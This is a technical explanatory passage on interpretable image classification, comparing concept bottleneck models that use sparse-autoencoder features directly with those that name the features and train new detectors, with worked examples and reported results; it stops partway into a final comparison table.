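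In an artificial test with a known hierarchy of concepts, an ordinary SAE switched off the general unit whenever a specific one was active, while the Matryoshka SAE kept both on. On a real language model, the Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction was slightly worse. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* applies the Matryoshka approach to images. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the Matryoshka ordering does not guarantee the same concepts in every training run.

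De Santis and colleagues used ordinary SAEs. These problems get worse as dictionaries grow, so they are probably a bigger risk with the 8,192 units used on ImageNet than with the 512 used on birds.

### Which layer, which features, how many concepts

Researchers must choose a layer before factorising its activations. Late layers are convenient for a CBM because the original classifier already separates the classes there with a linear function. To make this separation possible, the network maps images of the same class close together, which Fel and colleagues argue blends distinct concepts. For example, an early layer might have separate directions for wheels, windows and car bodies where a late one has only "car". Schrodi and colleagues take all their concepts from the last layer before the classifier and describe this as a limitation.

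The next choice is between pooled and spatial features. A late layer of a ResNet produces a grid of feature vectors, one for each region of the image, and pooling averages them into one vector. CRAFT uses pooled features and gets approximate locations from its crops. ICE factorises the grid itself, so it measures how much of each concept is present in each region. Fel and colleagues object that this can treat grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as two concepts. De Santis and colleagues use pooled features and recover the position afterwards. They weight the maps of the individual neurons by a unit's row of W_D and combine them into a heat map for that unit.

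The number of concepts depends on the task and the budget. Schrodi and colleagues tried between half and five times as many concepts as classes, and accuracy rose with the number. Their main models use 200 concepts for the bird dataset and 3,000 for ImageNet. SAEs for language models have had up to 256 times as many units as neurons, but De Santis and colleagues used at most four times as many because they pay for a language model to name and label every concept. They found no single set of training settings that worked for all their datasets.

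### Removing rare units

Many SAE units end up dead, meaning that they are not active for any training image. Others are active for only a handful. De Santis and colleagues count how many training images activate each unit and remove all units below a cutoff. To choose the cutoff, they feed the SAE's reconstructions into the original classifier and measure how much of its performance survives. The measure is the recovered loss:

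1 − (L(â) − L(a)) / (L(0) − L(a))

L is the classifier's cross-entropy loss, which is low when the classifier gives the right class a high probability. L(a) is the loss with the original features, L(â) with the reconstructed ones and L(0) with all features set to zero. If these are 1, 1.4 and 5, the recovered loss is 1 − 0.4/4, or 90%. De Santis and colleagues accept a drop of about one percentage point from pruning, but the drops they got were much smaller. The ISIC2018 dataset in the table contains skin-lesion images in seven diagnostic classes.

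| | CUB | ISIC2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone neurons | 512 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| SAE units | 512 | 512 | 8,192 |
| Average active units per image | 7.7 | 17.1 | 39.2 |
| Recovered loss, before and after pruning | 89.5%, 89.4% | 99.6%, 99.4% | 97.7%, 97.6% |
| Recovered accuracy, before and after pruning | 98.4%, 98.4% | 96.8%, 96.8% | 96.7%, 96.6% |
| Concepts left after pruning and merging similar names | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |

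On CUB, the reconstructions fail to recover about a tenth of the loss but less than 2% of the accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, while the loss also rises when the classifier becomes less confident in a correct answer.

An average over all images can hide damage to a rare class, because a unit that matters for only a few images hardly affects the average. The ISIC2018 accuracies in the table are less prone to this problem because they are balanced, meaning that each diagnosis counts equally, however few images it has.

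### What a good reconstruction proves

These figures show that a few active units per image carry nearly all the information the original classifier uses. This matters because a CBM built on units that had lost that information could not be accurate.

They do not show that the units are meaningful. In the three-photograph example, PCA rebuilt the features perfectly from directions that mixed tails with throats. An even worse dictionary could pass the test on CUB. If 200 of the SAE's units were detectors for the 200 species, the classifier would lose almost no accuracy, but the explanations would only repeat the class name. This is a real possibility because late layers blend concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out that measures of training quality do not test whether the features match meaningful concepts.

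In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs that reconstruct their inputs well also recover the directions those inputs were built from. They built artificial feature vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most common, and the best, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, the TopK SAE found 99.9% of them, while another type found only 3 of the 3,200, even though its reconstruction would normally pass as reasonably good.

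This test has 32 directions per dimension, which makes it much harder than the task De Santis and colleagues attempted on birds, so the 7 to 9% does not apply to their SAE. The corresponding figure can't be calculated for a real backbone, because its true directions are unknown. De Santis and colleagues therefore also looked at the images that most activated a random sample of units. When the other measures were good, most of the units seemed interpretable, "although this cannot be guaranteed".

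## The case for using the discovered features themselves as the bottleneck

Schrodi and colleagues put discovered concepts straight into the classifier, accepting that some may have no clear meaning. They think the explanation should use whatever an algorithm finds in the network's features, since nobody can know beforehand what the network has learned. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) adds that a concept list written without looking at the training images can miss how those images differ.

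Label-free CBMs train their concept detectors to imitate CLIP, so their explanations may not reflect how the original network classifies images. The detector for "forked tail", for example, responds to what CLIP matches with that phrase, while the original network may have told swallows apart by something else. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) argue that this differs little from replacing the original model with one built on CLIP. The detectors can also pick up CLIP's weaknesses, such as its tendency to be misled by writing in a picture.

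If a fixed formula computes the concept scores from the network's own features, no second model can add errors to those scores. An engineer who finds that a snow concept adds heavily to the "husky" score then knows that the network's features contain a direction for snow.

### Choosing concepts for each image

Schrodi and colleagues call their model an unsupervised concept bottleneck model (UCBM). They get the concept vectors from CRAFT. A concept's score is the cosine similarity between the image's feature vector a and the concept vector c_j:

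s_j = (a · c_j) / (‖a‖ ‖c_j‖)

The formula needs no training, but it almost never gives exactly zero. In the earlier three-photograph example, the bird with only a forked tail had the features (2, 1, 0). Its cosine similarity to the white-throat vector (0, 1, 2) is 0.2, because both vectors have a nonzero value for neuron 2. With 3,000 concepts, thousands of small values like this one enter the class scores.

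A sparse linear classifier doesn't solve the problem. It limits how many concepts each class uses, but 1,000 classes use different ones, so nearly every concept affects some class. Schrodi and colleagues therefore add a selector π that sets most scores to zero for each image. The class scores become Wπ(s) + b. They tried three selectors, each with a trainable offset o_j for every concept:

- **ReLU:** π_j = max(0, s_j − o_j)
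- **JumpReLU:** π_j = s_j if s_j > o_j, otherwise 0
- **TopK:** π_j = s_j − o_j for the k concepts where this difference is largest, otherwise 0

The offsets are needed because a cosine of 0.3 can be ordinary for one concept and unusually high for another. Suppose k = 2 and the photograph shows a barn swallow on a wire. The concepts have no names, so the table describes each one by the image crops that match it best. The numbers are invented.

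| What the concept's crops show | Cosine s | Offset o | s − o | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forked tails | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| blue backs | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| white throats | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| overhead wires | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |

If the weights for "barn swallow" are 3 for forked tails and 1 for blue backs, the class score is 3 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.25 = 1.45, before adding the constant. The wire has no effect on any class. In this example, ReLU would have kept all four differences, and JumpReLU would have kept all four cosines.

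The ReLU and JumpReLU versions need a second penalty, besides the usual one on the weights, to keep the number of active concepts low, while TopK controls that number directly through k. Early models relied too heavily on a single concept, so Schrodi and colleagues added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen concepts during training and forces the classifier to use more of them.

On ImageNet, the TopK version of UCBM used 42 of its 3,000 concepts per image and was 1.6 percentage points less accurate than the original network. When Schrodi and colleagues ran the earlier methods themselves, Label-free CBM used 4,238 of 4,521 concepts per image and VLG-CBM used 3,019 of 4,300. The reduction in concepts used was smaller on CUB, where UCBM used 64 of 200.

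These counts include every concept that affects any class. Explaining only the predicted class's score takes far fewer. On ImageNet, about five concepts cover 95% of the contributions to that score, compared with about nine when UCBM has no selector. The number also depends on the class. One concept is typically enough for a goldfish, while a golden retriever needs about 13.

### Erasing the saw blade

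Schrodi and colleagues tested whether a concept responds to what its crops show by erasing the blade from a photograph of a saw. The saw-blade concept's score fell from about 0.5 to about 0.25, moving it from first to fourth among the picture's concepts. The next three concepts kept their order, so the edit did not affect every score equally.

Three other pictures gave similar results. Removing the head and neck from a picture of an ostrich pushed three concepts out of the top five, and all three showed parts of an ostrich's head or neck. Removing a rabbit's ears or a guitar's neck also pushed out the matching concept.

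The test is more direct than a heat map because it changes the image and measures the effect. But four hand-edited pictures are a small sample, and half the saw-blade score remained after the blade was removed. Some of that remaining score may come from overlap between concept vectors, and some from other parts of the picture that usually appear with a saw blade.

UCBM also appears to behave like the network it came from. Both models recognise every ostrich in the ImageNet test set, and both do worst on laptops, where UCBM gets 20% right and the original gets 16%. UCBM loses about as much accuracy as the original on distorted images and relies on texture to a similar degree. Schrodi and colleagues expected this because the two models use the same frozen features.

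However, the new model and the original network do not share a last layer. Schrodi and colleagues train W from scratch on the class labels, so the new classifier can give a concept more or less weight than the original network did. In the husky example, the explanation would show that the original network's features contain snow, but the heavy weight on snow would be the new classifier's.

### One dictionary for several tasks

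Rao and colleagues make the same argument about CLIP and call their model DN-CBM, after "discover, then name". Its bottleneck is the hidden layer of the SAE they trained on web images.

Because CLIP also has a text network T, they can name the units without looking at pictures. Each unit c has a decoder vector p_c. If only that unit is active, the decoder returns a multiple of p_c, so p_c should resemble the CLIP vector of a picture that contains only that concept. Rao and colleagues therefore compare p_c with the text vectors of the 20,000 most frequent English words and pick the closest:

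name of c = the word v with the largest cos(p_c, T(v))

DN-CBM then freezes the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and the feature names, and trains one sparse linear classifier for each task. On Places365, a dataset of scenes in 365 classes, it reached 55.1% accuracy with one of its CLIP backbones, the same as a linear classifier on CLIP's original features. On ImageNet it reached 79.5%, compared with 80.2% for the linear classifier on the original features.

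Reusing the discovered features saves work because nobody has to ask a language model for new concepts for each task. Once someone has checked what a unit responds to, the result is useful for all later classifiers. For two junkyard photographs, "corrosion" contributed most, followed by "car" in one and "tractor" in the other, and these concepts matched what the pictures showed.

A general dictionary is less suited to specialised tasks. DN-CBM's advantage over earlier methods was largest on scenes, and Rao and colleagues suggest that their web images cover whole objects better than the body parts of animals. CLIP may distinguish two species of tern, but an SAE trained on images with hardly any terns is unlikely to learn a unit for the difference. The features an SAE finds therefore depend on its training images as well as on the network.

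### Concepts for parts of a picture

DN-CBM gives each concept one score for the whole picture, so it can detect a fence but can't show where it is. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains its SAE on the features of individual patches, the small squares CLIP divides a picture into. A unit's activations across the patches form a heat map without a separate method such as Grad-CAM.

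CLIP's patch features are noisy, so Wittenmayer and colleagues first average each patch with similar ones. They judge similarity using DINO, a vision network trained without labels. This makes the concepts easier to locate, but they no longer come from CLIP alone.

The Matryoshka SAE has 8,192 units, of which about 12 are active in each patch. In the configuration Alshami and colleagues used for their benchmark, the first and broadest of its six groups has 65 units and the last has 4,442.

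To connect broad concepts with specific ones, Wittenmayer and colleagues measure how often a unit j is active in the same patches as another unit i, counting strong activations more:

C_ij = (total activation of j in patches where i is also active) / (total activation of j in all patches)

Suppose "turtle shell" has activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in four patches, and "turtle" is active in the first three. Then C_ij = (4 + 3 + 2)/(4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 9/10. If this is above a chosen threshold, "turtle" becomes a parent of "turtle shell". The comparison has to use patches because cows often stand in fields, so comparing whole pictures could make "field" a parent of "cow".

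A unit's parents also help to name it. A later unit in a Matryoshka SAE encodes mainly what the earlier units leave out, so its vector alone may not be close to the right name. Wittenmayer and colleagues therefore add the parents' vectors and the decoder's constant to the unit's vector before searching for the nearest name.

On PartImageNet, the region where a unit is active overlaps with its best-matching part by 44% on average (shared area divided by combined area). This isn't directly comparable to the poor localisation Alshami and colleagues found for predefined concepts, because each discovered unit can be matched to whichever part fits it best, while a detector for a predefined concept such as "quadruped head" has to find that specific part.

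CFM's accuracy on ImageNet was 78.9%, slightly below DN-CBM's. In a separate experiment, increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 16,000 units raised accuracy from 78.2% to 78.6% but made the average concept harder to interpret, as a measure of how consistently each unit responds to similar regions fell from 0.488 to 0.418.

### Five features per class

Some researchers use the network's own neurons instead of a dictionary. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Q-SENN*, select 50 of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons and use an average of five for each class. For 200 bird species, they keep the 1,000 largest weights and set the rest to zero. They then replace each remaining weight with α or −α, where α is the average size of those weights, so that a feature counts for a class, against it or not at all.

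The method then retrains the network with the weights fixed and repeats the whole cycle. With only 50 features for 200 species, most features have to serve several species, which discourages single-species detectors. The equal weights also help, because a feature that two species both use with weight α adds the same amount to both scores and cannot separate them.

Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, simplify the last layer further. Each class gets exactly five features, and its score is their sum, with no weights or constant. An optimisation method called quadratic programming chooses the 50 features and assigns them to classes in one step. It favours features that

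- correlate with the classes they are assigned to
- differ from the other selected features
- respond to a small region of the picture.

Each class must have a different set of five features, which is easy because 50 features allow more than two million such sets. Two similar classes often share four features, so the fifth shows how the model separates them. For example, the shiny cowbird and the bronzed cowbird look almost identical, and the feature that separates them responds to the red eye that people also use to tell them apart.

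The QPM experiments on CUB, with each photograph cropped to the bird, gave these results:

| Model | Features used in total | Features per species | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 black-box model | 2,048 | 2,048 | 86.6% |
| Sparse linear classifier on its unchanged features | 809 | 5 | 78.0% |
| Q-SENN | 50 | 5 | 84.7% |
| QPM | 50 | 5 | 85.1% |

The original Q-SENN experiments reported slightly higher accuracy, 85.9% for Q-SENN and 86.7% for the black-box model. In both cases, five features per species nearly match the black-box model's accuracy, but only after retraining. With unchanged features, accuracy is about seven points lower on birds. The gap is larger on ImageNet, 58.0% for the unchanged features versus 74.2% for QPM.

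These models therefore give little support to the idea of explaining a network with the features it already has, because their explanations describe a new network. The new network may be the better one to use, though. On the birds with misleading backgrounds that Koh and colleagues created, Q-SENN classified 67.3% correctly, compared with 39.4% for the black-box model. A sparse classifier on the unchanged features got 36.0%, so sparsity without retraining did not help.

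In *DINO-QPM*, Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026) keep the backbone frozen but train a small network on top of it to produce new features for QPM to select from. They consider this network essential because a layer that only adds up five features cannot transform the backbone's features into more useful ones.

Retraining does not guarantee that each feature has one meaning. Norrenbrock and colleagues expect some of QPM's features to still respond to several unrelated things. Because this is hard to measure, they test other properties, such as whether a feature is used for many classes and whether its values fall into two clear groups.

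### When a bottleneck is only a change of basis

Sammani and colleagues also want to explain an existing classifier without CLIP, but they use a predefined set of concepts, 20,000 common English words. By "unsupervised" they mean that the weights between concepts and classes need no training.

The method first trains a small network to map the backbone's features into the space of a text encoder, a model that turns texts into vectors. It compares the mapped image vector f with the vectors of the class names to get class probabilities, and trains the network so that these match the original classifier's probabilities. This training needs images but no labels.

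Next they put the vectors of the 20,000 words into a table C and those of the class names into a table U, with one row per word or class. The concept scores are fCᵀ, the similarity of the image to each word. The weights are CUᵀ, the similarity of each word to each class name. Multiplying the two gives the class scores:

S = (fCᵀ)(CUᵀ) = f(CᵀC)Uᵀ

The Gram matrix CᵀC in the middle records how the dimensions of the text space vary together across the words. If it were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the class scores would be fUᵀ, the same scores the mapped image gives without any concepts.

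In that case the bottleneck would only be a change of basis, which describes the same vector with different coordinates. For example, an image with the features (2, 1) and a class with the weights (1, −1) give a score of 2 − 1 = 1. If the concepts are the perpendicular directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), the image's concept scores are 2.2 and −0.4, and the matching class weights are 0.2 and −1.4. The class score is still 2.2 × 0.2 + (−0.4) × (−1.4) = 1. Any other pair of perpendicular directions would also give 1, whether or not they meant anything to a person.

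The concept vectors don't have to be perpendicular, though the arithmetic is easier if they are. If they span the feature space, meaning that every possible feature vector is a combination of them, then any linear classifier on the features can be rewritten exactly as a linear classifier on the concept scores. For a backbone with 512 neurons, 512 random directions will almost certainly span the space, so high accuracy is no evidence that the concepts are good.

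The Gram matrix of 20,000 English words is not the identity, so it changes the predictions. For a ResNet-50, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.8% with the class names alone to 73.9% with the concepts. The formula doesn't make the scores or weights sparse, so generally all 20,000 words contribute to every class, and the few shown in an explanation may account for only a small part of the score.

The words may also not describe what the network detects, because the mapping learns only from class names. An image that the classifier recognises as a dumbbell therefore lands near the word "dumbbell" and other phrases that the text encoder associates with it. One of the top concepts for such an image was "lift arm on the side". Sammani and colleagues attribute this to the many training pictures in which an arm lifts the dumbbell, but the text encoder's association between the two phrases could also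 explain it.

UCBM avoids a pure change of basis in two ways. On birds it has 200 concepts for 512 neurons, so the concepts cannot span the feature space. On ImageNet it has 3,000 concepts for 2,048 neurons, and the selector and sparse weights impose the restriction instead. Schrodi and colleagues found that random directions work well when many are active but quickly lose accuracy when few are.

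An SAE allows a closer link to the original classifier. Its decoder rebuilds the features as a sum of concept vectors, so the original last layer can be applied to each part of the sum. A unit with activation h_j and decoder vector w_j adds

h_j (v · w_j)

to the score of a class whose original weights are v. Wittenmayer and colleagues use this property to label regions of a picture. They compare each rebuilt patch with the vectors of words such as "road" and can split the result into contributions from individual concepts. Averaged over eight tests, the overlap with the correct regions was 41.3%, compared with 41.4% for the features before the SAE.

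For classification, this would remove the need to train a new last layer. With the SAE that De Santis and colleagues trained on birds, each explanation would have about eight terms, one per active unit, plus a constant and the SAE's reconstruction error. This is the closest a CBM can come to explaining the network without relearning anything, but it doesn't make the eight units easier to understand.

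### What an unnamed unit can explain

A classifier that relies on "concept 1985" is hardly transparent if nobody knows what concept 1985 is. Schrodi and colleagues therefore show the image crops that best match a concept. They argue that pictures can convey more than a phrase, though they admit that text is faster to read.

A poor name also does less damage here than in a model with a predefined list. The phrase determines what the detector learns in a Label-free CBM, whereas DN-CBM names each feature after learning it. The name has no effect on the prediction, so anyone can correct it without retraining. Rao and colleagues found two units that were both named "bridge". After they added more specific phrases to the vocabulary, one became "arch bridge" and the other "suspension bridge". When "bridge" was removed and no better phrase was available, the units were named "prague" and "lisbon".

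Precise names are of little use if the concept isn't in the picture. Schrodi and colleagues looked at the five largest contributions for 11 images and counted how many of the concepts were visible:

| | UCBM | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 correct predictions | 31 of 35 | 12 of 35 | 15 of 35 |
| 4 wrong predictions | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

For an image of a broom beside a lake, Label-free CBM predicted "flute" and listed "mellow, flute-like sound" and "bagpipe". UCBM predicted "shovel" and listed concepts such as "rods" and "sticks", which at least explain the mistake. Users in a separate study also preferred UCBM's explanations. But the table covers only 11 images, and Schrodi and colleagues did the counting themselves. They had also written or edited some of UCBM's concept descriptions after looking at the crops, while the other two models were restricted to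 the phrases on their lists.

The crops also have a weakness. To correct a concept's score, a person needs to know what it should be for that image, and seeing the concept's nine best matches may not be enough to work that out.

Without an agreed meaning, nobody can count a unit's errors either. Schrodi and colleagues used the multimodal language model GPT-4o to name a concept from its nine best crops, and got "motorcycle racing". Two of the crops showed a baseball player and a cyclist, so the researchers suspect that the concept is really safety equipment. The unit is wrong about two of its nine strongest examples if it stands for motorcycle racing, but about none if it stands for safety equipment.

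## The case for naming the discovered features and training new detectors

Schrodi and colleagues could not tell whether one of their concepts stood for motorcycle racing or for safety equipment. De Santis and colleagues avoid this kind of ambiguity with their method, Mechanistic CBM (M-CBM). A multimodal language model proposes a name for each SAE unit, and a new detector trained to recognise what the name describes replaces the unit. If the name is "motorcycle racing", the new detector should ignore a baseball player, even if the unit responded to one.

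The argument for training new detectors is that guesses about what a unit does are hard to confirm, so a bottleneck made of the units themselves could show people names that don't match what the scores measure.

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason for the same doubt. They treat a concept as a set of data points and compare the set that people would pick out with the set that activates a unit. In this framework, naming a unit and finding the unit that has best learned a concept are different problems, and their answers can differ.

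Suppose 1,000 photographs show a forked tail. Unit A is active for 100 photographs, 90 of them with forked tails, so "forked tail" is a good name for it. But it misses the other 910, so a CBM that used unit A as its "forked tail" score would mark the tail as absent from most of the birds that have one. Unit B is active for 2,000 photographs, including 950 with forked tails, so it misses only 50, although "long tail" might describe it better.

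De Santis and colleagues still start from the units because they expect the backbone's own concepts to be easier to detect in its features than concepts from a written list, and better at separating the classes. They also hope people can learn from the machine. As a precedent, they cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

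### From units to names

For each unit left after pruning, GPT-4.1 is given the ten images that activate the unit most, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten images that do not activate it. Half of the inactive images are random, and the rest are those whose feature vectors are most similar to those of the active images. If a unit responds to the forked tails of terns, the similar images might show other white seabirds, so "white seabird" would not separate the two groups and GPT-4.1 would need a more specific description.

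The prompt forbids class names, and GPT-4.1 has to try again if it uses one. But the rule does not change what a unit responds to, so a unit that responds only to barn swallows will get a description of how barn swallows look.

The highlighting can also mislead. Some names from the skin-lesion images refer to skin tone, and De Santis and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the highlighted skin around a mole.

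Several units can get almost the same name. To find duplicates, the researchers put each name into a sentence that states the subject, such as bird species, and convert the sentences into vectors with a text-embedding model. They merge names into one concept if their vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.98. This threshold is so high that it catches little more than rewordings. For example, one explanation for a great grey shrike lists "gray body with white underparts" and "light gray body, black wings" as separate concepts.

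De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, a model with downloadable weights, and OpenAI's embedding model with an open one. The number of concepts left after merging fell from 278 to 195 for CUB, from 73 to 38 for ISIC2018 and from 2,648 to 1,768 for ImageNet. InternVL3.5 gave more generic names, so more of them merged. The vocabulary therefore depends on the language model as well as on what the backbone has learned.

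### A thousand labels per concept

Labelling every ImageNet training image for every concept would take about 3.4 billion labels. De Santis and colleagues label at most 1,000 images per concept and use the SAE unit to choose them. If they chose the images at random, a concept present in 1% of images would appear in only about ten of the 1,000.

The researchers choose up to 500 images that activate the unit, taking them from above the 95th percentile of activation. If fewer than 500 pass that mark, they take the 500 strongest, and if fewer than 500 activate the unit at all, they use nearly all of them. They then add an equal number of inactive images, again half random and half look-alikes. They spread both groups across the classes so that a concept's labels do not come mainly from one species or diagnosis.

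GPT-4.1 labels the images 25 at a time, in a 5 × 5 grid that mixes images that activate the unit with images that don't. Each request also includes the concept's name and a second grid of the 25 images that activate the unit most strongly. GPT-4.1 then marks the concept as present or absent in each image of the first grid. A thousand labels take 40 requests. Some of the labeled images come from the test set, so the researchers can check the finished detectors on images outside the training data.

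Naming costs about $0.02 per concept and labelling about $0.14, for a total of roughly $44 for CUB, $12 for ISIC2018 and $424 for ImageNet. Showing GPT-4.1 one picture at a time gives somewhat better labels, but would raise the cost of labelling ImageNet from $370 to $9,250 and the time from days to months. Running Grounding DINO, the object detector that VLG-CBM uses, over all of ImageNet for every concept on a written list would take about 300 days on one GPU.

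A drawback of the selection is that weakly active images rarely get a label. On ImageNet, each concept's unit is active in about 19,000 training images on average, and the active examples come from the strongest 5%. If a forked tail half hidden by a branch activates the unit only weakly, the new detector will be trained on few such tails.

### Learning from a table with gaps

The result is a table with one row per image and one column per concept. Each entry is 1 if the concept is present, 0 if it is absent and −1 if the image is not labelled for that concept. Most entries are −1, and the loss leaves them out because nobody knows before training whether those images show the concept.

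The concept detectors form a single linear layer on top of the frozen backbone. A sigmoid function turns each detector's raw score into a probability ẑ between 0 and 1. The loss for one labelled pair of image and concept is −ln ẑ if the concept is present and −ln(1 − ẑ) if it is absent, so a confident wrong answer costs the most. If Ω is the set of all labelled pairs, the training loss is

(1/|Ω|) × the sum of these losses over the pairs in Ω

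Here is an invented example with three photographs and two concepts:

| Photograph | Forked tail: label | ẑ | Loss | White throat: label | ẑ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | present | 0.8 | 0.22 | not labelled | 0.1 | – |
| 2 | absent | 0.4 | 0.51 | present | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 3 | not labelled | 0.9 | – | not labelled | 0.2 | – |

Three of the six pairs have labels, so the loss is (0.22 + 0.51 + 0.11)/3 = 0.28. Photograph 3 has no effect on training. Suppose it shows a forked tail. If the loss treated missing labels as "absent", as VLG-CBM does for concepts outside a class's list, the correct prediction of 0.9 would add a loss of 2.30, more than the three labelled pairs combined.

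Most concepts have more absent labels than present ones, so De Santis and colleagues also weight the loss by this imbalance. With 250 present and 750 absent labels, for example, each present label would count three times as much as each absent one.

The detectors stay fixed after this training. The researchers standardise each concept's raw scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and train the class layer on all the training images. A score below zero therefore means only that the detector responds to an image less than average, so an explanation can wrongly list a concept as absent when most images share it.

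The class layer minimises the usual classification loss plus λ times an elastic-net penalty on its weights W:

(1 − α) ½‖W‖₂² + α‖W‖₁, with α = 0.99

The second term adds up the absolute values of the weights. It pulls large and small weights towards zero equally strongly, so many end at exactly zero. The first term adds up their squares and makes up a much smaller share of the penalty. It matters when two concepts are near-duplicates. Weights of 2 and 0 have the same sum of absolute values as weights of 1 and 1, but their squares add up to 4 instead of 2, so the penalty slightly favours splitting the weight between the two concepts. De Santis and colleagues adjust λ until the explanations are as short as they want.

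For one photograph of a great grey shrike, the concepts that added most to the finished model's class score were "black mask across eyes" (4.64), "gray body with white underparts" (1.75) and "white wingbars on gray wings" (1.6). Two more concepts together added about half a point, and the other 273 together added almost nothing.

### PCBM-ReD: phrases instead of units

PCBM-ReD, the method in *Concepts from Representations*, also takes names from SAE units and then discards the units. Its backbone is CLIP, whose text network can produce a vector for any phrase, so the method trains no concept detectors and needs no concept labels.

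For each unit of an SAE trained on CLIP's image features, a multimodal language model describes the 20 images that activate the unit most. It first reasons about what each image shows, then summarises the appearance without naming the class. A second language model uses the 20 descriptions to propose ten phrases for what the unit might detect. It scores each phrase from 1 to 10, giving high scores to visible details that distinguish classes and low scores to shortcuts such as the background. Only phrases that score above 6 are kept.

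This filter makes the explanations more sensible, but less useful for finding out what the backbone relies on. CRAFT found jeans and tree trunks among the features a network used for chain saws. A filter against shortcuts would probably delete both phrases, even if the features still separated the classes using jeans and tree trunks.

Next, a greedy algorithm chooses a smaller set of phrases from which it can rebuild the image vectors. It adds one phrase at a time, always the one that lowers the total squared error most. Suppose a candidate phrase has the text vector t, and r is the part of t perpendicular to every phrase already chosen. Adding it lowers the error by

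Σ (I_i · r)² / ‖r‖², summed over the images i

where I_i is the vector of image i. If r is zero, the phrase adds nothing and the algorithm discards it. The chosen phrases are therefore linearly independent, but that is weaker than having different meanings. Because the formula divides by ‖r‖², a near-synonym can still win if the small difference between the two vectors happens to help the reconstruction.

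To score a new image, a procedure called orthogonal matching pursuit picks phrases one by one and writes the image's vector as a weighted sum of their text vectors c_j, plus a remainder. PCBM-ReD throws the remainder away and trains a linear layer on the sum. The class scores are

Σ w_j (Wᵀc_j) + b

where w_j is the amount of phrase j in the image. These amounts are the concept scores, and Wᵀc_j holds the phrase's weight for each class. Sparsity applies to the amounts, not to the weights.

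In practice the amounts are not very sparse. The researchers allow at least 650 nonzero amounts per image, while the shared space of their main CLIP model has 768 dimensions, so at most 768 phrases can be linearly independent. No photograph of a bird shows 650 separate visible properties, so a nonzero amount cannot mean that the phrase describes the picture. With so many phrases in use, the bottleneck is also close to a change of basis.

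As one would then expect, PCBM-ReD is nearly as accurate as a linear classifier on CLIP's own features, averaging 87.0% against 87.4% over 11 datasets. LaBo, a CBM whose concepts come from a language model, reached 85.7%. Tests with smaller bottlenecks are better evidence that the phrases matter. On three of the datasets, average accuracy had almost levelled off at 300 phrases and was still reasonable with 50.

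The same tests support taking names from the backbone. With an identical selection procedure, phrases from CLIP's features gave higher accuracy than phrases from a language model or from WordNet, a dictionary-like database. Accuracy fell when the phrases came from a different image encoder. In a survey, 39 volunteers also rated PCBM-ReD's explanations higher than LaBo's for being visible in the image and for describing it correctly. Food was an exception, because cooked ingredients are hard to describe from a photograph, while a language model can list them from the dish's name.

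Like CLIP, and unlike M-CBM, PCBM-ReD can classify images without training on labelled classes. Its rebuilt image vectors stay in the space that CLIP shares between images and text, so they can be compared directly with class names. Average accuracy in this setting was 69.7%, the same as CLIP's. For backbones without a text network, the researchers suggest that a language model could use captions to sort images by whether they contain a concept. The sorted images would then serve as examples for learning a new direction, which would bring the method close to M-CBM.

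### Explaining the old classifier or replacing it

An M-CBM shares little with the original classifier except its backbone. Its detectors are trained on GPT-4.1's labels, so they can use any direction in the backbone's features, including directions the original last layer did not use. Its class weights are trained on the true classes rather than the original's predictions. Suppose the original tends to mistake astronauts for shovels because of their bulky trousers. Training discourages the M-CBM from making that mistake, so its explanations may not show that the original makes it.

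Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, distinguish methods that explain a trained model from CBMs, which are "meant to replace the original black-box model". They call an explanation completely faithful if a rule that uses only the explanation reproduces the model's output for every input. Otherwise, they measure the average distance between the rule's output and the model's.

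They add that the rule must be simple, because it represents the calculation a reader does to get from the explanation to the prediction. It should also match the model's scores for all classes, not only the winning one. When they applied these requirements to methods that explain trained models, many explanations with convincing pictures reproduced the model poorly.

One could test an M-CBM as an explanation in the same way, by comparing its class scores with the original black-box model's on each image. Comparing their accuracies cannot replace this test. On birds, the black-box model is right 76.7% of the time and the M-CBM with short explanations 73.7%. Two models with those accuracies could disagree on as few as 3% of the photographs, or on about half if they never made a mistake on the same one.

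De Santis and colleagues ask whether CBMs like theirs can serve as "interpretable approximations" of the original models. In MIT News, De Santis says the aim is to "read the minds of these computer vision models", and Andreas Hotho, a data scientist who was not involved, sees a path to explanations that are "more faithful to the model". These descriptions fit the source of the concepts better than the finished classifier, because the SAE units show which distinctions the backbone has learned, but the new detectors and class weights do not necessarily use those distinctions as the original classifier did.

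De Santis and colleagues retrain the detectors because their priority is a model that people can understand. Someone who uses the M-CBM instead of the original model also has less need to know how the original worked. But the researchers write that the prediction of concepts "remains a black box", and that nobody has a systematic way to check whether a detector uses the intended evidence or something that merely occurs with it.

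A wrong name has a different effect in each design:

| | Source of the concept score | Effect of a wrong name |
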